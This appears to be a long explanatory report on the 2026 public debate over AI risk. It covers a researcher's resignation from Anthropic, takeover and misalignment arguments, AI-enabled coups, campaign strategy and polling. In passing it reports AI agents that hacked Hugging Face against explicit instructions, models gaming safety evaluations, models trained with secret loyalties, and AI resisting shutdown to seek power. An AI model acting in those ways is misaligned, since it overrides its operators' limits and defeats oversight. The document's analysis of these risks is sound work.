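Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, as Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Curi reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His account is therefore evidence of what his colleagues believed and the pressure they were under, rather than of any particular misconduct.

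People inside and outside the industry had raised such concerns before, as Huamani (2026) noted for the Associated Press. Yet by 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, when he made a similar complaint. paddo attributes the difference to the replies, and that seems at least partly right. Stanciuc quotes Evan Hubinger's reply, which said that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Many people were also learning for the first time that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe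 of 10 or 20 percent, or higher, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes.

Amodei agreed about the danger but not the remedy. In an essay on pacing AI development, published the day before the interview, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

#### What he gave up and what he kept

Anthropic employees don't own any of their shares outright until they have worked there for six months. Coxon told Curi that he had left after four months, before he owned any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The company had already begun the process of going public in June, so he knew a stock offering was probably coming. If he had stayed two more months, he would have owned his first shares shortly before it.

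It is unclear how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. paddo says four months, but also says that Coxon joined in July, which would make it about two, and mentions critics who say six weeks. In each case, he left without shares. The shorter his stay, the less he saw of Anthropic's culture and the further he was from receiving the money he gave up.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) repeats his point that he does not profit if his statements inflate Anthropic's value. He could still gain through OpenAI if frightening talk raises the value of every leading AI company, but the temporary ban he suggested would probably lower the value of those shares. He also said he was leaving the industry, and so gave up a very high income. But he became famous almost overnight, which could be valuable to someone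 starting a career in advocacy.

#### Three readings

People who see Coxon's warning as a sales pitch can point to its timing. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* observed that the company's prospectus was due in three weeks. But a company that wanted free publicity would be unlikely to choose a researcher who called it irresponsible and proposed banning its main activity. Coxon himself had little to gain from the offering. The warning may still have helped Anthropic whatever he intended, a claim close to Seymour's, but that would not explain why he spoke.

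The second reading is that somebody organised the whole thing. Skeptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Later that month Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public-relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, had been booking his interviews, although he had insisted that he was working with no outside organisation. One anonymous source said that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with the resignation. Pirate Wires's summary survives in a forum post, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026). On the conservative site RedState, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) presented the report as proof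 that Coxon had misled the public.

If the report is right, Coxon said something false about his arrangements, and people should trust him less when he talks about them. The claim about Soares would also mean that someone at the firm knew the date beforehand. Pirate Wires is hostile to effective altruism and relied on unnamed sources, but the early newspaper interview shows that Coxon had planned his announcement to some extent. Planning is common among whistleblowers, who get only one chance to be heard. It would be much more damaging if the firm or its donors had paid him to resign or written his posts, but Pirate Wires alleges neither in its summary. A booking agent's involvement also doesn't explain why Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, said Coxon was right.

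The remaining explanation, that Coxon was honest despite the personal loss, fits the main facts best. He gave up shares and a career to say something that colleagues confirmed. He could still have been frightened, enjoyed the attention, accepted professional help and been less than candid about that help. People also sometimes make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, as members of doomsday sects do, so his sacrifice is better evidence that he believed the warning than that it was true.

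### How much an interested warning is worth

A motive argument judges a claim by why the speaker makes it. To make this precise with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. Before any warning, a given technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain warns about 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and, by mistake, about 90 of the 900 safe ones. She is eight times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a safe one (80 percent against 10 percent). Of the 170 technologies she warns about, 80 are dangerous, so her warning raises the chance of danger from 10 percent to 47 percent.

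Now suppose the expert owns shares that rise when people are afraid. He warns about the same 80 dangerous technologies, but also about 540 of the safe ones. He is only 1.33 times as likely to warn when a technology is dangerous as when it is safe. A third expert would lose money and her career by speaking, so she usually keeps quiet, and warns about 25 of the dangerous technologies and 45 of the safe ones.

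| Expert | Warnings about 100 dangerous technologies | Warnings about 900 safe ones | How much likelier a warning is if the danger is real | Chance of danger after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has nothing to gain | 80 | 90 | 8 times | 47% |
| Gains from fear | 80 | 540 | 1.33 times | 13% |
| Pays a high price to warn | 25 | 45 | 5 times | 36% |

The interested expert's warning is very weak evidence, but it still raises the probability that the danger is real from 10 percent to 13. It would count against the danger only if he were more likely to warn about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, and showing that he profits from the warning doesn't establish that. Somebody who concludes that Altman's warning is false because he gains from it is treating weak evidence for the danger as evidence against it. Reassurance should likewise carry little weight when it comes from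 someone who sells chips or invests in AI start-ups.

The costly warning is slightly weaker evidence of danger than the disinterested one because giving up shares removes only one motive. A person who resigns may still want fame, or may belong to a group where everyone already believes in the danger. Critics of Coxon sometimes mention the many colleagues who did not resign. With these numbers, an expert's silence when speaking is costly lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 10 percent to 8, because most people in her position would keep quiet whether or not the danger was real.

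Treating such warnings as independent would be a mistake. Two independent warnings of the costly kind would raise the chance to 74 percent, but Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments and knew many of the same people. If one is wrong, the other is likely to be wrong for the same reason. Hubinger presumably also had shares in Anthropic. He had less to gain from telling future shareholders that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence, so that part of his reply is more informative than the part about how dangerous AI is.

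## How AI safety researchers' own arguments differ

Coxon and Hubinger were summarising a much longer argument when they warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares set out that argument in full in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and most of it is unrelated to who owns the AI.

### The misalignment argument

In outline, the book's argument is:

1. Companies grow AI instead of designing it. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and nobody can look at the numbers and tell what the model wants.
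2. Training a model to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it behave as if it wants things. It keeps going when its first attempt fails, and it looks for ways around obstacles.
3. What it ends up wanting will differ from what its makers intended.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so people would be in its way.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
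6. People get only one try. They can test their methods on weaker systems, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone.
7. Companies and countries are racing, so somebody will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to argue that training can give an AI goals its developers did not intend. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar gave them energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. A taste for sweetness reliably led people to energy while nearly all sweet things contained sugar, but not once people could make sweeteners without it. A model that has learned to please the people who rate it might likewise behave well until it is powerful enough to achieve its goal in some other way. The analogy is limited because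 engineers, unlike natural selection, have intentions and can test a model, find a fault and retrain it.

Companies' incentives matter mainly at the last step of the argument, because competition rewards haste. If nobody were in a hurry, the first six steps would be a reason to wait until researchers had solved the problem. Incentives also matter a little earlier, because customers pay for AI agents that don't give up, but a charity trying to cure cancer would also want persistent agents.

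Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) are more cautious in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the report treats loss of control as a hypothesis, and as more likely if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they have "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society". This definition is broader than Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument, since it also counts an AI that faithfully obeys a dictator as misaligned.

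The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, a short official summary of the report, mentions risks to the labour market as an example of the report's "systemic risks". BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, another summary, describes a trade-off between getting a product to market quickly and testing it thoroughly. Testing is also becoming less reliable, because models can game the evaluations.

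### How likely researchers think it is

People who understand every step of this argument still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some experts covered in the international report call it implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously.

In a 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, showed how much the overall risk estimate depends on each step in the argument. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The table's last column gives invented figures for a more worried reader, who is sure that the technology is possible and doubles two of the most disputed probabilities.

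| Step | Carlsmith | More worried reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies can build highly capable AI that plans and acts | 65% | 100% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 80% |
| Some of the AI seeks power and does enormous damage | 65% | 65% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% |
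| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All of these | 5% | 32% |

Carlsmith soon raised his own overall estimate to more than 10 percent. An estimate near Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent would require every step to be almost certain. Soares has objected that dividing the question this way makes catastrophe look unlikely because it assumes that disaster requires a long series of events, whereas he thinks survival does. If people had to get five independent things right to survive, with an even chance of each, their chance of survival would be about 3 percent. Most of the disagreement is about whether disaster or survival is harder to reach, which neither calculation can settle.

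A narrower dispute is about whether people get only one try. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who also takes the danger very seriously, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that researchers can learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems before they face one that could kill everyone. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face are some evidence for both views. They disobeyed explicit instructions in order to finish a task, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but they killed no one, so people have a chance to learn from the failure. Whether the companies do so depends partly on how much time they think they can spare, so competition between them is a bigger problem for Christiano's more hopeful view.

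### Safety research about power and labour

Critics often say that AI safety research ignores power. Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the Brookings Institution as saying that the dominant discussion of AI safety mainly serves technology institutions and people in rich countries. But in the first four months of 2025, people concerned with AI safety published three substantial works about who would hold power once AI could do most jobs, and none of the three depends on an AI disobeying its operators.

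The first was *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that the danger from AI was not a PR stunt. The paper begins with the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff and customers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human managers will lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals.

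*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how people would lose influence to AI. In the economy, they would lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. Culture would fill up with material made by AI, some of which could exploit human weaknesses. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI would govern without much democratic participation. Trouble in one area would make the others worse, since rich companies run by AI could pay for lobbying and for media that favoured them. Eventually people could not reverse the process, although nobody had planned it. Owners would lose influence too, because a shareholder who no longer understands what her company does has little real control over it, even if she owns all of it.

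Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In his view, they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest and organised resistance. He makes the same objection to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance weakens as people become less necessary, which is much of their point. If so, workers who resist while employers still need them have a far better chance than those who wait.

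*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is about people who seize power deliberately. Even a dictator needs the help of soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can leak a plan or fail to turn up. AI could remove this check in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Somebody at an AI company could train a model to have a secret loyalty to himself, which its successors might inherit if it helped to build them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone who tried to stop them.

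Davidson and his co-authors want companies to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems, so that no single group is far ahead. These demands concern power and are addressed partly to the chief executives of AI companies, whom they treat as possible coup leaders.

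In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine borrow an idea from the economics of oil. Countries that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, because the government's income does not depend on whether people are healthy, educated or content. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on any state or company that can replace its workers. Suppose a government collects $80 billion from taxes on pay, and spending $10 billion on schools would raise pay by a fifth. The extra $16 billion in tax more than covers the cost of the schools. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and taxes on pay supply only $10 billion, the same rise in pay brings in $2 billion, and a government that cares only about money will stop paying for schools.

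Norway became rich from oil without neglecting its people, which Drago and Laine attribute to the strong democratic institutions it already had. So they want to strengthen democracy before AI weakens people's bargaining power. They also want companies to build AI that makes workers more useful, and they want its ownership spread widely. They expect employers to replace junior staff first and then move up the organisation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen in jobs exposed to AI. This fits the prediction, though it has other possible explanations, and it falls far short of showing that a government has stopped needing its citizens.

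These works are good evidence against the claim that safety research ignores power, but three works are weaker evidence of how much the field as a whole cares about it. Like the misalignment argument, they rely on historical analogies and reasoning about incentives rather than data. They differ importantly from most left-wing arguments about AI. Sanders, for example, blames the greed of particular billionaires, while Kulveit and colleagues, and to a large extent Drago and Laine, describe pressures that would act on decent owners too.

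### Two test cases

Sanders and Bannon usually mention two dangers together, loss of control over AI and corporate power, but the arguments about them are separate. The argument about loss of control would still apply if a laboratory owned by its workers built a superintelligence it could not control. If a single company owned a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly, only the argument about corporate power would remain.

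| Argument | Workers own an AI they cannot control | One company owns an AI that obeys it perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment | Everyone may die. Nobody should build it until researchers can show how to control it. | No danger of this kind. |
| Owners against workers | Little to object to, because the workers own it. | Workers lose their income and bargaining power. The public or the workers should own it. |
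| AI-enabled coups | Nobody can use it to seize power, because nobody controls it. | The company's leaders could take over the state. Outsiders should audit the AI, and several institutions should have access to AI of similar strength. |
| Intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment | Little to add, since loss of control comes at once. | Institutions stop needing people. Countries should spread AI's benefits and strengthen democracy first. |
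| Consent | The workers are risking everyone's life without permission. The public should decide. | The company is making a decision for everyone without permission. The public should decide. |

Someone who thought ownership was the whole problem would have no reason to stop a worker-owned laboratory from building superintelligence. Its members might be more careful than Anthropic's shareholders, since none of them would become a billionaire by hurrying. But they would still have rivals, and they might believe it was better to build superintelligence themselves than to let Elon Musk build it first. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google. In *The AI Factions*, Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, calls people who put ownership first "AI populists" and says they begin by asking "who has power?", whereas every other faction begins with a view of what AI is.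 A campaigner who asks only that question will miss a case in which no human has power.

A safety researcher who worked only on misalignment would miss the danger of an obedient AI, and might even cause it, because much of the field has been trying to invent a reliable way to make AI obey. Success would remove the danger of a misaligned AI in a workers' laboratory, but it would also make it possible for a company to build an AI that follows its orders. Safety researchers therefore have a serious reason to care about ownership, and Davidson and his co-authors in effect make this point when they ask who would give the orders.

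Changing who owns an obedient AI does not fully solve the problem either. If 5,000 workers owned it, the other eight billion people would still have lost their bargaining power and would depend on those workers' goodwill. Drago and Laine's argument therefore supports spreading power across a whole society more than it supports a workers' cooperative.

Some measures that reduce the risk of losing control of AI increase the risk that someone uses it to seize power, and vice versa. Putting all advanced AI into one closely guarded national project could end the race to build it and give researchers time to learn how to control it, but it would also create the concentration of power that a coup leader needs. Giving everyone a copy of the most capable AI would prevent a monopoly, but would be disastrous if nobody could control the copies. A ban on superintelligence would rule out both dangers for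 as long as it held.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, safety advocates publicly attacked Anthropic, which had a better reputation among them than any other company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while the company "races to build it first". This accusation combines the dangers of both test cases. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

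The Center for AI Safety organised it. Amodei had signed the center's own extinction statement three years earlier. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The safety advocates who signed included Nate Soares, David Krueger, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI. Émile Torres, Gary Marcus and Bannon's colleague Joe Allen also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quoted Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything".

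The list is so mixed that the number of signatures is poor evidence of what safety researchers think. The organiser's identity and the signers from the safety movement are better evidence, and they make it hard to argue that the movement works for Anthropic. Some signers also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes freely downloadable models that compete with Anthropic's. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he profits from them should be equally suspicious of these two signers.

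The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) supports the statement with three charges. One is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus and its plan for "closing the loop" supports this charge.

The second charge was that in February Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will slow down or add safeguards, by dropping its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had already called this the removal of "a core safety commitment". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the same change from the ethics side of the long dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. She thinks Anthropic always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little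 about ordinary failures, and she said it was now dropping the "veneer of safety" that it had used as marketing. Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model is a partial answer, since the company did slow down alone. But the delay was voluntary, and without the old commitments Anthropic is free not to pause next time.

The third charge in the statement is that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which sounds like David Sacks. In its announcement, the center makes nearly the opposite charge, that Anthropic tried to weaken AI safety bills. The center's version has some basis, because in 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that narrowed California's SB 1047. But Anthropic later said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it also endorsed SB 53, so its record is more mixed than either accusation suggests.

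Anthropic had defended itself against similar criticism after Coxon's resignation by saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A company could have some of the strongest safeguards in its industry and still be unsafe if its competitors are worse.

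Safety advocates had also attacked Anthropic before. A post on an effective altruism forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, called its governance weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. Others in the movement still prefer that Anthropic lead. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable or to keep the most responsible ones ahead. The second strategy makes sense if a race is unavoidable and the leader would use its advantage to be careful. The statement's signers doubt at least one of these assumptions, and their wording suggests they also fear what a company might do once it has convinced itself that its power is good for everyone.

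### Whether to campaign against the companies

Some advocates want to go beyond criticising one company and present AI safety as part of a general fight against corporate power. One of them is themayadecline (2026), who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and makes the case in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, a post on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum. The writer now advises the Guardrails Alliance, a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions that opposes the much richer groups backing pro-AI candidates, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Guardrails Alliance*.

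The campaign manager argues that any law that meaningfully reduces the chance of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce AI companies' profits, so safety advocates should expect OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose them when it matters. Laws against other harms, such as AI that denies people health benefits or takes their jobs without compensation, would also cost the companies money, and would help society withstand a catastrophe. The safety movement therefore has the same opponents as unions and the populist left, and can borrow a message that already wins elections.

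Pauses and bans aimed at preventing extinction do seem likely to cost AI companies money, but many laws that would cost them money, such as a rule making them pay authors for training data, would do nothing to prevent extinction. A movement that measured its success by how much it hurt the companies could win a series of victories without reducing the danger from superintelligence.

Transformer's article makes a more practical case for a coalition. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that conversations about extinction among rich tech workers would never bring out hundreds of people. He thinks protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and he blames the problems in all these areas on billionaires with too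 much power and no restraints. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks the movement has to "take side roads to get to the destination". Extinction comes last among the public's worries about AI, so in Transformer's view it may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all.

The inside strategy had also made people suspicious. Two years earlier, 17 AI safety experts surveyed about the field's mistakes complained mainly that it was too theoretical and too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders could not easily tell the movement's private fundraising and deal-making from an attempt to gain power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, suggested that people would suspect something had gone wrong if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change.

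Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement would be a mistake. He thought complicated arguments about loss of control would attract few people. Most would join because of jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, and those causes would gradually take over. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits and still check its progress by counting deaths, but nobody can observe the chance of extinction falling. An AI safety movement would therefore have no similar way to tell whether it had lost its original aim. Leicht prefers narrow groups, such as the youth organisation Encode, that each speak for a particular set of people.

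Leicht later gave an example of what he feared. A draft bill would have improved safety but overridden many state laws on AI, as the industry wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran adverts against Trahan, the member of Congress behind it. Leicht complains that the adverts attacked the loss of state laws and never mentioned the bill's safety merits. This is decent evidence that safety groups can lose sight of safety in a political fight. However, a professional advocacy group ran the campaign without pressure from a mass movement, so keeping the public out may not prevent the problem. The group may also have thought the state laws did more for safety than the bill would, a possibility Leicht partly accepts.

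He also worried that opponents would call a movement fake if safety donors paid to create it. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in The Dossier, has since made that accusation against Humans First. It says that effective altruists set up the group and recruited a War Room correspondent to make it look bipartisan. Leicht thinks such accusations also discredit people who oppose the companies for their own reasons. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill. He believes they did so partly because the opposition to the ban, whose leaders included Steve Bannon, was plainly genuine.

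Other critics fear polarisation. A reader who commented on the article in Transformer liked much of it but warned that its strategies could make AI a left-right issue. The reader thought the populist right could come to hate both extinction risk and a future in which nobody can get ahead by working, if someone explained them in terms the right already uses. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* had earlier described activists who wanted to imitate the climate movement. That precedent should worry them, because climate change became one of the most partisan issues in America, and Trump has already told the UN that the same people are behind both alarms. Blaming billionaires may be less divisive than it sounds, since Bannon does it too, but a message from Mamdani's campaign manager will probably not reach many of Bannon's listeners.

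Anger at executives can also turn violent. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI. Many people outside the AI world cheered the attack online, while PauseAI, whose public chat server the suspect had used, condemned it. Transformer argues that a well-organised movement would give such anger a peaceful outlet. Its example of the risk is Sherman. The Center for AI Safety had dropped him about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words.

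Supporters of a movement can answer some of these objections by pointing out that the anger already exists. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, another post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the populist movement is "happening regardless" and that safety advocates can only decide whether to help shape it. Leicht also wrote that AI safety had no demand as simple and ambitious as leaving the European Union. The Sanders and Casar bill has since supplied one, a permanent ban on superintelligence, which should go out of date more slowly than a limit on a particular kind of model. But if a government took over the companies, anti-corporate language would be a poor way to defend that ban, because supporters who had learned to blame corporate greed would have little reason to object to a publicly owned superintelligence that nobody could control.

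## Effects on public opinion and elections

Campaigners who want to blame the AI companies and critics who think this would backfire both rely on claims about what the public believes and how it votes. Polls, message tests and the 2026 elections provide a good deal of evidence, nearly all of it American.

### What people fear

In September 2026, soon after the warnings from inside Anthropic, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent thought they should stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI development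 than stop it.

The results depend heavily on the question. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June and found that 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. Quinnipiac's number was higher even though YouGov's question covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, perhaps because Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is easy to agree with. People can also be concerned about something they think is unlikely. The safest reading is that a large majority of Americans find the danger worrying and about a quarter expect it to happen.

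Americans seem to care about human control of AI and about jobs roughly equally. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC carried out in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most of the public therefore wants both, although people who debate AI professionally often present them as rival causes.

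Party differences vary by question. The table combines YouGov's figures with those from three other 2026 surveys: the AP-NORC poll, as broken down in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026); the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey (2026); and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

| View | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% | 46% | 37% |
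| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Worried about losing their job or some hours to AI, among employed people (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41% | 50% | 32% |
| Want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (AI Policy Institute) | 86% | 88% | 83% |

The off switch has the broadest support, but respondents give up nothing by endorsing it, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. In the same survey, support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the description.

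The ideological gap in concern about extinction from AI is fairly new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. Since then, the share has risen to 61 percent among liberals but is 44 percent among conservatives. People who fear that AI will become as partisan as climate change can point to this trend, but conservatives would probably have become less worried if they had come to see extinction as a left-wing cause. Liberals may simply trust AI less now that Donald Trump supports the industry.

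People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationally than about its effect on their own. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey, reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. But in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that 27 percent of voters were fairly or very worried about losing their own job to AI within two years, while 47 percent were not worried at all. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway he uses.

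In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 47 percent must have held both views. Those people presumably do not see the warnings as a sales pitch, because if they did, they would distrust the executives without worrying.

### Whether extinction is an elite worry

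Nearly three-quarters of Americans share the fear of extinction, so it can't be only an elite concern. It could still be stronger among rich or educated people, and none of these polls breaks down the extinction question by income. The closest evidence is about AI in general, where poorer people are more pessimistic. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In households with incomes above $200,000, 60 percent expected more good and 30 percent more harm, compared with 26 percent and 59 percent in households below $50,000.

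Education makes less difference. Among white voters, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 46 percent of college graduates and 41 percent of non-graduates were optimistic about AI's future. Toscano and Stone found that graduates were less worried about their own jobs, though about one in five was still fairly or very worried. Working in technology also makes little difference. YouGov found that 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41 percent of all respondents. It is possible that rich and educated people are the most afraid of extinction, but this would go against the pattern for AI as a whole, and the claim would need figures to support it.

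Outside the United States, occupation seems to have little effect on support for regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no differences in support between occupations and no effect of political ideology. People who saw AI as a high risk, and people who knew more about it, supported regulation more strongly.

The impression that extinction is an elite concern probably comes from who campaigns about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard science book talk raised its median estimate of existential risk, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent after it. The audience had chosen to attend, and the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. It is good evidence that one long conversation can alarm people already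 interested in the subject, but weak evidence about how others would respond.

Many people fear that AI will cause human extinction, but most of them do not treat it as a political priority, and a much smaller group gives money or changes careers because of it. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not list AI. Roughly 2 percent did both. When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

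### Which messages move people

The best-known advice to campaigners is to talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

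The researchers' main evidence is a test with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four random messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents participants from rating every message highly.

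Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score. Trump voters responded relatively well to messages about weapons, and people aged 25 to 34 responded relatively well to those about inequality.

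The poor result for inequality deserves more attention than it has had, because inequality was the theme closest to an attack on billionaires. But a message about inequality need not blame anyone in particular, and one that did might have done better. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could change the theme's score. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Bad writing may also have lowered the score for extinction.

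A more basic limit is that the method ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure how many people each one persuades. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition. Their other evidence, Google search data, shows that interest in "AI extinction" stayed very low, while stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots caused sharp rises in searches. They admit that search data are volatile and that their psychological explanations, such as people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, come from research on other subjects.

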